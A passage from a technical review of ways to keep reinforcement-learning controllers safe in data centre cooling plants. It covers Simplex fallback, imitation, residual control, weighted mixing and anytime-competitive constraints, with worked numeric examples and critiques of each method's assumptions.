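The module also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If it returned control as soon as the air fell below 26.5 °C, the policy might warm the hall again and the two controllers could alternate every few minutes. Mehmood and colleagues require a larger margin for the return than for the original switch. If the 2.5 °C allowance for one check interval were doubled, the module would wait until the air was below 24 °C. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead keeps the backup controller in charge for a minimum time, long enough for the system to settle. A chiller plant may need both rules,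 since a chiller that can start only once every two hours cannot follow frequent switches between controllers.

The guarantee holds only if the backup is safe, and a sequence of operations rarely comes with a proof of safety. In the *LC-Opt* simulations, the rules kept the servers in range only about 77% of the time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two solutions. Engineers can verify the backup thoroughly in advance, or the software can simulate the backup's response while the system runs and always keep a recently checked safe plan ready. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach and proves it safe without using any internal details of either controller. In simulated groups of F-16 aircraft, it prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes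 issued unsafe commands. For cooling, this approach would again require a good model of temperature.

A fixed threshold avoids running that model at every step, but it must be set for the worst conditions the plant might face, so it is too cautious in all others. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) addresses this trade-off by constructing the safe region during operation to suit the current context. A cooling version might allow up to 28 °C on a quiet night but only 26 °C when a large computing job is about to start.

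Fallback is the design used most on real cooling plants, since both Google's 2018 system and BCOOLER relied on it. But the published accounts of those systems do not define a recoverable region. BCOOLER returned control to the existing controller after measuring a violation beyond the tolerated amount, whereas a Simplex system has to switch before a violation occurs.

### Imitation followed by improvement

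The policy can also first learn to copy the existing controller's recorded decisions, then take over the plant and improve from experience. In the example, it would start with a setpoint near 7 °C and raise it towards 11 °C only as the results supported the increase.

Chen, Cai and Bergés (2020), in *Gnu-RL*, give a full account of a controller of this type, which they first presented in 2019. Its policy is a small planning program instead of a large neural network. It contains a linear model of how a room's temperature responds to heating or cooling, and uses the model to plan ahead. During the copying phase, training adjusts the model to minimise

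$$\sum_t \left( w\,\|x_{t+1}-\hat x_{t+1}\|^2 + \|u_t-\hat u_t\|^2 \right)$$

Here *u* is the old controller's command and *û* is the one the policy would have given. The actual next temperature is *x*, and *x̂* is the policy's prediction of it. The weight *w* sets how much the predictions matter compared with the commands. Once in control, the policy makes small random changes to its planned action and adjusts the same model to increase its reward.

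Building on an existing controller can greatly reduce the training a learned policy needs. In a simulated office building, Gnu-RL held the temperature as well as a simple conventional controller from its first day. An earlier learned controller needed 47.5 simulated years to match the building's existing controller. Gnu-RL used 6.6% less heating than the best version of that earlier controller, but only about 3% less than the conventional controller, at a similar level of comfort.

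Improving the policy's decisions also worked better than improving its predictions. When Chen and colleagues trained another copy only to predict temperature more accurately, its predictions improved, but the expected share of dissatisfied occupants rose to 19%, compared with 10% for Gnu-RL.

Gnu-RL then controlled the flow of cool air to a 20 m² conference room for three weeks in June 2019, within the room's existing minimum and maximum airflow. Early on, the policy cooled the room too much before meetings, even though it had copied the old controller with little error. In the second week it cooled too little, but by the end it followed the target temperature reasonably well. Its typical temperature error over the trial was about 0.6 °C, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 °C for the old controller in June of the previous two years.

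Cooling demand was 16.7% lower than in those earlier years, after adjustment for outdoor temperature. Some of that saving probably came from Gnu-RL having the meeting schedule and a sensor that counted people, while the old controller cooled the room from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day. A data centre has no empty hours in which to cut cooling. The trial also measured cooling delivered to the room, which is not proportional to the electricity used.

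The method transferred badly to the Indiana house. Mulayim and colleagues had planned to use Gnu-RL there but found it unworkable and built a modified version, Ibex-RL. Its training records came mostly from periods with a constant temperature setting. After copying them, the policy gave almost no weight to keeping the house at the desired temperature and let the house get cold on the first day before correcting itself. Later, its model implied that sunshine cooled the house.

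Much of its 20.9% energy saving came from lower indoor temperatures. For the same difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, the saving was 8%. The equivalent in a data centre would be a controller that saved energy largely by letting the servers run warmer.

Imitation gives the policy a reasonable starting point at best, and it doesn't guarantee safe behaviour after further training. Gnu-RL's training method restricts how much the policy can change in one update, but small changes add up. A policy that raised the water setpoint by 0.2 °C a day would take it from 7 to 11 °C in 20 days. The advantage is that the design doesn't permanently limit savings, since the policy can eventually abandon everything it copied.

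Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues (2025), in *Practical deployment of reinforcement learning for building controls*, also used imitation to prepare a learned controller for use in real buildings. Su and colleagues note that safe reinforcement learning has seldom run in real environments, and then mainly in low-risk ones such as building energy management.

### Residual control

In residual control, the rules keep running and the policy adds a correction, or residual, to their output. A limit *b* keeps the correction small:

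$$u = u_{\text{rules}} + \max\bigl(-b,\ \min(b,\ \delta)\bigr)$$

The policy in the example wants a correction *δ* of +4 °C. If *b* is 1.5 °C, the plant receives 8.5 °C.

This design preserves the rules' responses to problems such as heatwaves. If the policy adds 1.5 °C to the rules' setpoint and a heatwave makes the rules lower that setpoint from 7 to 5 °C, the plant's setpoint falls from 8.5 to 6.5 °C. This happens even if the policy has learned nothing about heatwaves, whereas a policy with full control would have to recognise the heatwave itself.

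The limit on the correction is an action constraint. It keeps the setpoint within 1.5 °C of the rules' choice but doesn't guarantee a safe temperature. If the rules chose 7 °C and that was barely cold enough, 8.5 °C will be too warm. Since excessive cooling usually only wastes energy, an operator could set different limits in each direction, such as 1.5 °C warmer and 4 °C colder.

Rules with memory, such as trim and respond, can cancel the policy's correction. Suppose the policy adds 1.5 °C to the rules' setpoint of 7 °C, and the warmer water triggers requests for more cooling. If each request lowers the rules' setpoint by 0.3 °C, as in *LC-Opt*, five requests lower it to 5.5 °C, and adding the correction brings the plant back to 7 °C. The servers remain safe, but the saving is lost. A policy trained as if the rules were fixed would also have learned the wrong effect of its corrections.

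The other drawback is that the limit permanently caps savings. If each extra degree saved 3% of chiller energy and 11 °C was safe, the plant would save about 4.5% instead of 12%. An operator could widen the limit as evidence accumulated, but the policy would then operate in conditions it had no data on.

Johannink and colleagues applied residual reinforcement learning to robots in 2018. Cheng, Verma and colleagues (2019) report in *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* that this work improved performance in experiments. None of the cooling trials described earlier used a bounded correction to the rules' action. Zhan's offline method came closest, but it penalised distance from recorded actions during training and enforced no limit in operation.

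### Weighted mixing

Cheng and colleagues take a weighted average of the two controllers' actions:

$$u = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,u_{\text{learned}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,u_{\text{prior}}$$

A larger *λ* gives more weight to the existing controller.

| *λ* | Weight on the rules | Setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11.0 °C |
| 1 | 50% | 9.0 °C |
| 3 | 75% | 8.0 °C |
| 9 | 90% | 7.4 °C |

The method's main purpose is to make training more reliable. Reinforcement learning can produce very different policies from the same data and settings just because the random starting values differ. Cheng and colleagues prove that mixing divides the variance that learning adds to the policy by (1 + *λ*)². If several training runs produced setpoints with a standard deviation of 2 °C, a *λ* of 3 would reduce that to 0.5 °C.

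The price is bias towards the existing controller. If 11 °C is the best setpoint, a *λ* of 3 leaves the plant 3 °C short of it. Rearranging the formula shows how close this is to residual control:

$$u = u_{\text{prior}} + \frac{u_{\text{learned}}-u_{\text{prior}}}{1+\lambda}$$

The mixed action is the rules' action plus a scaled-down correction. Scaling alone doesn't firmly limit the mixed action, because training rewards the policy for the results of the mixture, and a policy with unrestricted output might learn to compensate with extreme values. For example, if the rules choose 7 °C and *λ* is 3, a policy output of 23 °C produces a mixed action of 11 °C. Restricting the policy's output to 5 to 13 °C keeps the mixed action between 6.5 and 8.5 °C at the same weight.

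Under stronger assumptions, Cheng and colleagues also prove that the system stays within a region around its target while the policy learns. The region shrinks as *λ* grows. The proof needs an existing controller designed to withstand disturbances, a roughly correct linear model of the system and a bound on the model's errors. A verified controller for a single cooling loop might meet these conditions, but a typical sequence of operations, with its thresholds and timers, would need much more analysis to qualify.

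The experiments covered balancing a pole on a cart, controlling one car in a line of five and driving a simulated racing car, but not cooling. In the first two, the best results came with *λ* at about 4 or 5, which gave the existing controller roughly 80% of the weight. Smaller values made learning erratic, and larger ones left little room for improvement. In the pole-balancing test, mixing also beat a policy that used the existing controller's behaviour only for pre-training. This is some evidence for keeping the existing controller involved after learning starts, although balancing a pole is much simpler than running a chiller plant.

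A fixed weight treats familiar and unfamiliar conditions alike. Cheng and colleagues therefore also tested a version that raises *λ* when the policy's recent estimates of its future reward have been inaccurate:

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\max}\bigl(1-e^{-C|\delta|}\bigr)$$

In this formula *δ* is the latest error and *C* sets how strongly the weight responds to it. With a *λ*<sub>max</sub> of 9, a small error for which *C*|*δ*| is 0.1 gives a *λ* of about 0.9 and a setpoint of 9.2 °C. If the error grows twentyfold, *λ* rises to about 7.8 and the setpoint falls to 7.5 °C. This version performed very well in the tests and was the best of all on the racing car. In a data centre it would shift control towards the rules after a large error. It would react too late to the first such error, and not at all to a stuck sensor whose readings matched the policy's expectations.

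Mixing also works only with continuous settings. If the rules output "on" for a chiller and the policy outputs "off", there is no intermediate command to send.

### Learning-augmented control with untrusted forecasts

Related theoretical work covers how far a controller should trust a machine learning forecast of unknown accuracy. In *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) mix a controller that ignores forecasts with one that trusts them completely. Their *λ* ranges from 0, for no trust in the forecast, to 1, for full trust, which is the opposite direction from Cheng's.

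Suppose the rules set the water temperature to 7 °C without considering future server load, while a controller using a forecast of low load for the afternoon sets it to 11 °C. A *λ* of 0.5 gives 9 °C. If the forecast is right, the plant gets some of the saving it would have had at 11 °C. If a large computing job arrives instead, the water is 2 °C colder than it would have been under the forecasting controller alone.

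Li and colleagues measure performance by the *competitive ratio*, the controller's total cost divided by the lowest cost possible with perfect knowledge of the future. They prove that it is at most

$$1 + 2\|H\|\,\min\left\{\frac{\lambda^2\varepsilon}{\text{OPT}}+\frac{(1-\lambda)^2}{C},\ \ \frac{1}{C}+\frac{\lambda^2\,\overline W}{\text{OPT}}\right\}$$

*ε* measures the forecast error, *W̄* measures the size of the forecasts, and OPT is the lowest possible cost. *H* and *C* are constants of the system. The table uses invented values: 2‖*H*‖ and *C* are both 1, and in the right-hand column *ε* and *W̄* are each ten times OPT.

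| Trust in the forecast, *λ* | Bound with perfect forecasts | Bound with very bad forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 11.00 |

Giving a forecast half weight gains most of the benefit when it is perfect, with a fraction of the risk when it is bad. The best weight depends on the forecast error, which nobody knows in advance, so Li and colleagues also give a version that keeps choosing the *λ* that would have worked best on the forecasts so far. Its bound levels off as the forecast error grows, provided the disturbances and the forecasts both vary smoothly. That condition would be hard to meet if server load jumps when a training job starts.

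They tested the method on robot tracking, electric-vehicle charging and pole balancing, but not on cooling. The proofs assume that the system is linear and that its equations are available to the controller. Yang and colleagues criticise learning-augmented methods in general for assuming known dynamics, because the dynamics of many real systems are unknown.

The guarantee also concerns total cost over the whole period, so like a limit on average overheating it could permit one dangerously hot hour.

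### Conservative exploration

Conservative exploration uses the existing controller's past performance as an allowance for experiments. Wu and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 for *bandit* problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. Garcelon and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning in 2020. In a simple form, the learner must satisfy

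$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} V(\pi_k)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,n\,V(\pi_{\text{rules}})\quad\text{for every } n$$

with probability at least 1 − *δ*. *V* is the expected score of the policy used in episode *k*, *α* is the share of performance that the operator is willing to give up, and *δ* is the accepted chance of failure.

If each day is one episode and a day at the rules' 7 °C scores 100 points, an *α* of 5% means the average expected score must never fall below 95. The learner stays at 7 °C until it has built up enough surplus to cover a cautious estimate of how badly a day at 11 °C could go.

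| Days at 7 °C so far | Points so far | Points required after the next day | Lowest expected score allowed for that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 400 | 475 | 75 |
| 19 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 0 |
| 59 | 5,900 | 5,700 | −200 |

Each safe day adds to the surplus, so the constraint allows a worse experiment later. After four days, the learner can try 11 °C only if it is confident that the expected score is at least 75. After two months of following the rules, it may use up the entire surplus on one day with an expected score of −200. If a day on which the servers overheat scores −200, the constraint permits the outage.

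A policy with a good expected score can still overheat the servers without using up the allowance, because *V* is an average over random weather and server load. The constraint itself may also fail with probability *δ*. An operator that accepted a 5% chance of failure at each of 20 sites should expect a failure at about one of them.

If the score combines energy and temperature, weeks of energy savings can outweigh an hour of overheating. Tracking violations separately would not prevent such overheating if the limit applied only to their running total.

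Here, the rules provide a record of acceptable performance. The learner progresses more slowly because it has to earn each experiment through good results, but unlike residual control, the method places no permanent limit on the setpoint. If 11 °C proves safe and scores well, the resulting surplus allows further trials, and 11 °C can eventually replace 7 °C. The method suits decisions such as a company's advertising, where losses on one day can be made up on another. It suits cooling less well because a week of low energy costs does not undo an outage.

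The original work on conservative exploration was theoretical and did not address data centre cooling. Yang and colleagues, who do consider cooling, argue that such methods can exceed their limits during early exploration. They propose a limit on accumulated cost that holds at every step of every episode.

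## Limiting the learned policy's cost at every step relative to the rules

Yang and colleagues proposed *anytime-competitive reinforcement learning*, which limits a cost such as overheating. At every step, the learned policy's total cost so far can be at most a set amount above what the rules would have incurred. They presented the method in 2023 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and gave data centre cooling as one of two main examples of where it could help, but their experiments were on other problems.

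### The case for using cooling rules as the standard

Their argument about cooling runs roughly as follows:

1. A data centre's cooling has to keep temperatures within a suitable range, and should do so efficiently.
2. Rule-based controllers have run cooling systems for many years and have verified performance in keeping temperatures suitable.
3. The rules may waste energy, and reinforcement learning can reduce that waste.
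4. An unreliable learned policy can overheat equipment and interrupt critical services. The risk is highest while the policy is first exploring on the real plant.
5. A limit on average cost can still fail badly in a particular episode, so the policy needs a limit that holds at every step of every episode.
6. Nobody can guarantee such a limit without some knowledge of the system. Reliable rules provide a standard for it, and a safe action to fall back towards.

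The trials described earlier support most of this, but the claim that the rules have verified performance is weaker. Yang and colleagues cite Luo and colleagues for it, but Luo and colleagues ran their trials in commercial buildings, where the rules broke some of the limits on measured results.

Years of operation are still decent evidence that a set of rules copes with ordinary conditions. The rules need only be safer than an untested policy to serve as a standard during early exploration, and they very likely are. However, operators want servers to stay below a fixed temperature, so a guarantee that servers will overheat only slightly more than under the rules is less useful if the rules let them overheat.

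### The constraint

After *h* steps of an episode, which might be a day of operation, the policy must satisfy

$$J_h \le (1+\lambda)\,J_h^{\dagger} + h\,b$$

- *J* is the total cost under the learned policy so far.
- *J*† is the total that the rules would have run up over the same steps, with the same weather and server load.
- *λ* is the extra cost the operator will accept as a proportion of the rules' cost.
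- *b* is a fixed extra amount that the operator will accept per step.

The cost is separate from the reward, which in cooling would measure energy savings. Suppose each step has a cost of 1, plus 1 for every degree above the temperature limit. If the rules would have had a total cost of 12 over ten steps, then with *λ* = 0.5 and *b* = 1 the learned policy's total can be at most (1 + 0.5) × 12 + 1 × 10 = 28.

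Most earlier methods limit the expected cost, which is an average over possible episodes, so they can permit rare, severe overheating, as in the earlier degree-hours example. The constraint above applies at every step of each episode, so low costs in some episodes cannot offset a high cost in another.

### Why the constraint is hard to enforce

Nobody can observe what the rules would have cost while the learned policy is in control. Computing the action the rules would take now does not show what state the hall would be in if they had been running all day, because the learned policy has already changed the hall's temperature.

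A policy can also meet the constraint at one step but leave itself unable to meet it at the next. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, describes this problem for a similar constraint. Suppose that in a cooling version with a *λ* of 0.5 and no *b*, the rules' total cost is 10 and the learned policy's is 15, exactly at its limit. The learned policy has let the hall get warm, so its next step will cost at least 3 even at full cooling. The rules would have kept the hall cooler, and their next step would have cost only 1. The limit therefore rises to 16.5, but the policy's total rises to at least 18, so no available action can meet the constraint.

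The policy therefore has to hold back part of its allowance for the later effects of what it does now.

### What the method has to know in advance

In the 2023 method, Yang and colleagues get round the missing information by limiting how far the policy's commands depart from the rules' commands. They then work out the most that such a departure could cost. This requires five pieces of information about the plant and the rules:

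- *L_c*, the most that a step's cost can change for each unit of change in the temperature or the command
- *L_f*, the most that the next temperature can change for each unit of change in the present temperature or the command
- *L_π*, the most that the rules' command can change for each unit of change in temperature
- *p(k)*, the largest share of a temperature difference that can remain after the rules have run for *k* steps
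- *ε*, the lowest possible cost of a step

The first three are *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how steeply one quantity can respond to another. Yang and colleagues call the requirement behind *p(k)* the *telescoping property*. If the rules took over two copies of the same hall, one slightly warmer, this property would set a known limit on how far apart the two temperatures could be later.

Together these numbers give *Γ*, the most that a departure of one unit can add to the cost of the present step and all later ones. Far from the end of an episode, it is

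$$\Gamma = L_c\Bigl(1+(1+L_\pi)\,L_f\sum_{k\ge 0}p(k)\Bigr)$$

Suppose, for example, that *L_c* and *L_π* are 1, *L_f* is 0.5, and half of any temperature difference disappears at each step, so that *p(k)* is 0.5<sup>*k*</sup>. A departure of 1 °C can then raise the present cost by at most 1, the next step's by at most 1, the one after that by at most 0.5, then 0.25, and so on. These limits sum to 3, which is *Γ*.

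These ceilings are the only information about the plant's behaviour that the method requires. The corrections described earlier used a thermal model to predict the temperature after each command, whereas this method uses the worst case that the constants allow.

### The allowed deviation and the projection

The algorithm keeps a running allowance, *D*, which Yang and colleagues call the allowed deviation. It starts at *λε* + *b*. At each step:

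1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The software looks up what the rules would do in the plant's present state.
3. If *Γ* times the difference between the two is no greater than *D*, the plant receives the policy's action.
4. Otherwise, the software moves the action towards the rules' action until it just satisfies that condition. This is the projection.
5. The software observes the cost and updates *D*.

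The update takes the larger of two figures:

$$D_h=\max\{\,D_{h-1}+\lambda\varepsilon+b-\Gamma d_{h-1},\ \ R_{h-1}+\lambda\varepsilon+b\,\}$$

Here *d* is the size of the last departure from the rules. The left-hand figure works like a bank balance, which receives *λε* + *b* at every step and pays for each departure at its worst-case price. The right-hand figure uses the costs observed so far:

$$R_{h-1}=\sum_{i=1}^{h-1}\bigl((1+\lambda)\,\hat c_i^{\dagger}-c_i-\Gamma_{i,h}\,d_i\bigr)$$

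In this sum, *c* is the observed cost of a past step and *ĉ*† is the least that the rules could have cost at that step. The last term reserves enough to cover any future effects of past departures.

Continuing the example, let *λ* be 0.5 and let *ε* and *b* both be 1. The first allowance is 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5, so the policy can depart from the rules by 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 °C. If the rules set the supply air to 20 °C and the policy proposes 23 °C, the plant receives a setpoint of 20.5 °C.

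Suppose that step turns out to cost 4. The departure of 0.5 °C can have accounted for at most 0.5 of this, so the rules would have cost at least 3.5. The later effects of the departure could still add up to 1. This gives

$$R_1 = 1.5\times3.5-4-1=0.25$$

The bank balance is 1.5 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the figure based on observed costs is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75. The software uses 1.75, so the next departure can be up to about 0.58 °C. Following the rules now gives the policy more freedom later. If it had followed them exactly and the step had still cost 4, the next allowance would have been 3.5, enough for a departure of about 1.17 °C.

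Over a longer period, the outcome depends heavily on the observed costs. This table applies the update formula to a policy that proposes a temperature 3 °C above the rules' choice at every step.

| Step | Departure allowed if every step costs 1 | Departure allowed if every step costs 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 °C | 0.50 °C |
| 2 | 0.50 °C | 0.58 °C |
| 10 | 0.94 °C | 0.50 °C |
| 20 | 1.65 °C | 0.50 °C |
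| 39 | 3.00 °C | 0.50 °C |

A cost of 1 is the lowest possible, so the rules could not have done better on that step. Each such step adds to the allowance, and by the 39th, a little over three hours in with five-minute steps, the plant receives everything the policy proposes. When every step costs 4, the cost could be due to either the policy or the weather, so the software treats the policy as the cause and keeps it within half a degree of the rules.

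The method can therefore allow larger savings than a fixed limit on corrections, but the policy can make larger corrections only while costs stay close to their minimum.

### The unavoidable loss of reward

Keeping the policy near the rules means giving up some energy savings. Yang and colleagues prove that the reward lost, compared with the best policy that has no constraint, is at most

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{h=1}^{H}L_{Q}\left[\eta-\frac{\lambda\varepsilon+b+\Delta G_h}{\Gamma}\right]^{+}$$

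*H* is the number of steps in the episode. *η* is the largest difference between the best policy's action and the rules' action, and *L_Q* is the most reward each unit of that difference can be worth. Δ*G* is any extra allowance earned from observed costs, and it equals *R* when *R* is positive. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

If the best setpoint is always 3 °C above the rules' and each degree towards it saves up to 2 kWh a step, the loss with no extra allowance is at most 2 × (3 − 0.5) = 5 kWh a step, or 500 kWh over 100 steps. Raising *λ* or *b* reduces this loss. A *b* of 8.5 would remove it, because the policy could then move the full 3 °C from the first step, but the operator would have to accept up to 8.5 units of extra cost at every step.

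Yang and colleagues call this loss inevitable, meaning that no amount of learning removes it. But the formula gives only an upper bound, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

The full method trains the policy with the projection in place, and includes the current allowance and the history of costs and departures in the state. The policy can then learn to follow the rules when departing from them would gain little, and save its allowance for when departing would gain more. Yang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the extra loss from imperfect learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero. If the total grows with the square root of the number of episodes, as in a simple case they analyse, quadrupling the number of episodes would halve the average.

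The history makes the state larger at every step, which could be a problem over long episodes. Yang and colleagues suggest summarising the history in fewer numbers.

### Experiments on computing workloads

The main experiment simulated a data centre in which a policy sets how much energy to use each hour on computing jobs that can wait. The reward rose with revenue and fell with energy use beyond the available renewable supply. The cost depended on the backlog of unfinished work and was never below 1. The control prior ran as much work as possible to keep the backlog small. Yang and colleagues built the simulation from 2019 records of renewable generation in California and of demand on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and kept the last two months for testing.

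A policy trained only for reward had far higher costs than the control prior. Its worst episode had a cost of 5,015.62, compared with 34.95 for the prior. Its average was 2,070.14, compared with 27.92, so high costs were not confined to a few unusual episodes.

Another policy, with a limit on expected cost, met that limit on average but broke the every-step constraint in 27.5% of test episodes when *λ* was 2 and in 58.6% when *λ* was 6. Violations increased even though a higher *λ* loosens the every-step constraint, probably because it also loosened the limit on expected cost. If training pushes the average cost right up to its limit, many individual episodes will end up above it.

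No policy that used the projection had any violations, not even one with random weights, although that policy's reward was poor. Training with the projection also gave a higher reward than adding it after training.

These results show that the projection can restrain a very bad policy, but the constraint was fairly loose. Assuming that each episode lasted 24 hours, the test's settings of *λ* = 2 and *b* = 2 would allow a total cost of about 153 in the control prior's worst episode, more than four times the prior's own cost. Operators might not feel well protected by a limit that allows four times as much overheating as under the rules.

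A second experiment simulated a small data centre that runs AI models on renewable energy stored in a battery. The policy chose how much energy the models used, and the cost penalised the use of fossil energy. The reported results cover only reward. The every-step constraint reduced reward more than a limit on expected cost did, and raising *λ* from 5 to 7 made the reduction smaller.

### A dangerous spike within the limit

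Yang and colleagues did not test cooling, so the analysis below is an inference from their formulas and mostly uses the constants of the worked example.

The constraint applies to accumulated cost, so it permits a short period of severe overheating after a long period of low cost. Suppose the learned policy copies the rules for 99 steps and both incur a cost of 1 per step. If the rules would incur 1 again at step 100, the limit on the total is 1.5 × 100 + 100 = 250. The policy has accumulated 99, so the constraint permits a cost of 151 in a single step, or 150 °C above the temperature limit.

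The algorithm is stricter than the constraint because it reserves part of the allowance for later effects. By step 100 the allowance has grown to 150, which permits a departure of 50 °C from the rules and a cost of at most 51. The cost could reach 151 only if step 100 were the last of the episode, because there would then be no later effects to reserve for.

A simple cap on the command would rule out a setpoint of 70 °C, which no real plant would accept. But a policy could still use the same allowance for a smaller departure that lasts longer. If the operator capped the supply air at 27 °C, supplying air at that temperature instead of the rules' 20 °C would use 21 units of allowance per step, of which the policy would get 1.5 back. It could stay at 27 °C for at least seven steps, or 35 minutes. Suppose the cooling units in the small hall from the earlier airflow example were supplying only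 60% of the air that the servers draw. At that supply temperature, the inlet temperature would settle at about 33.9 °C, above the 32 °C limit for class A1 hardware, compared with about 26.9 °C under the rules.

A steeper penalty for high temperatures would help. If the cost were 1 plus the square of the degrees above the limit, a cost of 151 would correspond to about 12 °C of overheating instead of 150 °C. But a steeper penalty also raises *L_c*, which increases the worst-case cost of every departure from the rules. If the temperature could reach 15 °C above the limit, *L_c* would be 30 and *Γ* would be 90.

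| | Cost rises by 1 per degree | Cost rises with the square |
|---|---|---|
| Departure allowed at step 1 | 0.5 °C | 0.017 °C |
| Departure allowed at step 100, after following the rules | 50 °C | 1.7 °C |
| Time to reach a 3 °C departure if every step costs 1 | about 3 hours | more than 4 days |

The squared penalty makes the spike much less dangerous, but for the first few days the policy could do little that the rules would not do.

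Shorter episodes would also limit how much unused cost allowance a policy could build up. If a new episode began every hour, or 12 steps, the constraint could permit a cost of at most 19 in one step. However, each new episode would compare the policy with what the rules would do from the hall's condition at that point. A policy could therefore warm the hall a little every hour without its earlier overheating counting against it.

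Yang and colleagues limit accumulated cost because, they argue, critical systems directly require it. They treat methods that keep a system out of forbidden states as addressing a separate question. An operator could presumably use both, with a temperature check to prevent spikes and the cumulative limit to prevent a long series of small violations. The operator would then rely heavily on the temperature check to prevent outages, and that check would need the accurate thermal model that this method otherwise avoids.

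### Rules that switch equipment on and off

The proofs require the rules to respond smoothly, meaning a small change in the plant produces a small change in the command. Many cooling rules don't work this way. If a second chiller starts when the load passes 400 tons, a plant at 399.9 tons runs one chiller and a plant at 400.1 tons runs two. The command changes by a whole chiller however close the two loads are to the threshold, so no finite *L_π* describes this rule.

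The same threshold breaks the telescoping property. The two plants started out almost identical, but half an hour later the water in the plant with two chillers might be 2 °C colder. Even if the initial difference were ten times smaller, the later difference would still be 2 °C.

Commands from setpoint rules can also jump. Under the version of Guideline 36 that Naug and colleagues used, a single cabinet passing its warning threshold can change the next adjustment to the coolant setpoint from a rise of 0.1 °C to a fall of 0.6 °C. Many rules also include waiting times, so their next command depends on how long a condition has lasted as well as on the present readings, and the state would have to include those timers.

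The projection would also work badly for on/off decisions, for the same reason that weighted mixing does. The policy would have to copy the rules until it had built up enough allowance to make the whole change.

Yang and colleagues say that their assumptions suit many continuous systems, such as cooling. That is reasonable for fan speeds, valve openings and water temperatures within a fixed operating mode. A practical design might therefore use the rules to choose which chillers run and apply the method only to the continuous settings. Luo and colleagues similarly used hand-written rules to choose the number of chillers. The thresholds would still be a problem because a change in water temperature could cause the rules to start or stop a chiller.

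### Constants that someone has to know

The guarantee holds only if the constants are at least as large as the true values, even in unusual conditions. In the small hall, reducing the share of the servers' air that comes from the cooling units affects inlet temperature about six times as much when the share is 40% as when it is 100%. An engineer who measured this effect only during normal operation would set the constant far too low for the conditions in which the guarantee matters most.

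Choosing high values is safe but restricts how far the learned policy can depart from the rules. The table shows how the first departure in the worked example shrinks when temperature differences take longer to disappear under the rules.

| Share of a temperature difference left after each step | *Γ* | First departure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 0.50 °C |
| 90% | 11 | 0.14 °C |
| 98% | 51 | 0.03 °C |

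A plant with a lot of stored water could be close to the bottom row, because the water warms and cools slowly. The constants can also become wrong as equipment wears out or fails.

Yang and colleagues answer some of this. They point out that other researchers assume or verify similar properties, and that engineers can estimate the constants from what they already know about a system. The only downside of cautious estimates is lower reward, since the guarantee still holds. They also argue that nobody could guarantee a limit at every step without knowing some key properties of the system, and they would like future methods to need milder assumptions.

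The argument that some knowledge is necessary is convincing, and Luo and colleagues likewise found it impossible to guarantee hard limits on future readings. But the argument doesn't establish that a real cooling plant has the properties this method needs, or that anyone could estimate them closely enough to leave a useful allowance. Someone would have to measure them on a plant to find out.

### When the rules themselves fail

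Because the constraint is relative to the rules' cost, it loosens when the rules perform badly. If a pump failure would raise the rules' cost from 1 to 10 per step, the limit on the learned policy's cost rises from 2.5 to 16 per step.

The algorithm also lets the policy depart further from the rules as the hall gets hotter. In the worked example, suppose the policy follows the rules exactly at the first step. If that step costs 1, the next departure can be up to 1 °C. If it costs 10 because the hall is badly overheated, the next departure can be up to 2.2 °C. The larger limit helps if the policy can cool the hall better than the rules do, but it allows a warmer setpoint as well as a cooler one. A faulty sensor that reads too high would also raise the limit.

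The projection can also restrict the policy when its choice is correct. It limits departures from the rules in both directions, so if the policy detects overheating and chooses 17 °C when the rules give 20 °C, the projection allows only 19.5 °C at first. An operator might want to remove the limit on extra cooling, but Yang and colleagues' proof doesn't cover that change.

The rules themselves can fail. In simulations by Naug and colleagues, they divided coolant poorly between groups of servers, which caused temperature violations both in the groups that received too much and in those that received too little. A policy that had to stay close to those rules would have repeated part of the mistake.

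There is still a case for using rules as a standard, because a relative limit prevents a learned policy from making things much worse than they would have been under the rules. That may be all an operator needs to allow a trial. But the limit doesn't protect against dangers that the rules already fail to handle.

### Follow-up work to 2026

No published study appears to have tested the method on a real or simulated cooling plant. The 2025 follow-up by Yang and colleagues comes closest. It describes how temperature, energy and the risk of overheating in a data centre would fit into its formulas, but its experiments are on water pumps, and it leaves data centres to future work.

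The pumps fill rooftop tanks in tall buildings. A controller can cut costs and carbon emissions by pumping when electricity is cheap and clean, but the tank must stay close to half full in case of a fire or a supply failure. The constraint drops the 2023 method's fixed allowance *b* but is otherwise the same. It applies to a risk score that rises with the square of the water level's distance from its target.

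The team simulated 20 buildings for a year. The table shows each controller's worst risk ratio in any test, and lower is better. The ratios appear to be relative to the lowest risk possible with full knowledge of the future, since the control prior itself scores 2.04 rather than 1.

| Controller | Average energy cost | Average carbon | Highest risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control prior | $7,344 | 17,994 kg | 2.04 |
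| Learned policy alone | $6,169 | 16,123 kg | 6.17 |
| Learned policy with a limit on expected risk | $6,584 | 16,820 kg | 4.60 |
| Combined method, *λ* = 0.4 | $6,872 | 17,037 kg | 2.76 |
| Combined method, *λ* = 0.8 | $6,690 | 16,526 kg | 3.40 |

The combined method never broke its constraint, even when the team added large random errors to the water demand. With a *λ* of 0.4 it kept about 40% of the learned policy's saving in energy cost, and with a *λ* of 0.8 about 56%. An every-step limit can therefore leave room for worthwhile savings.

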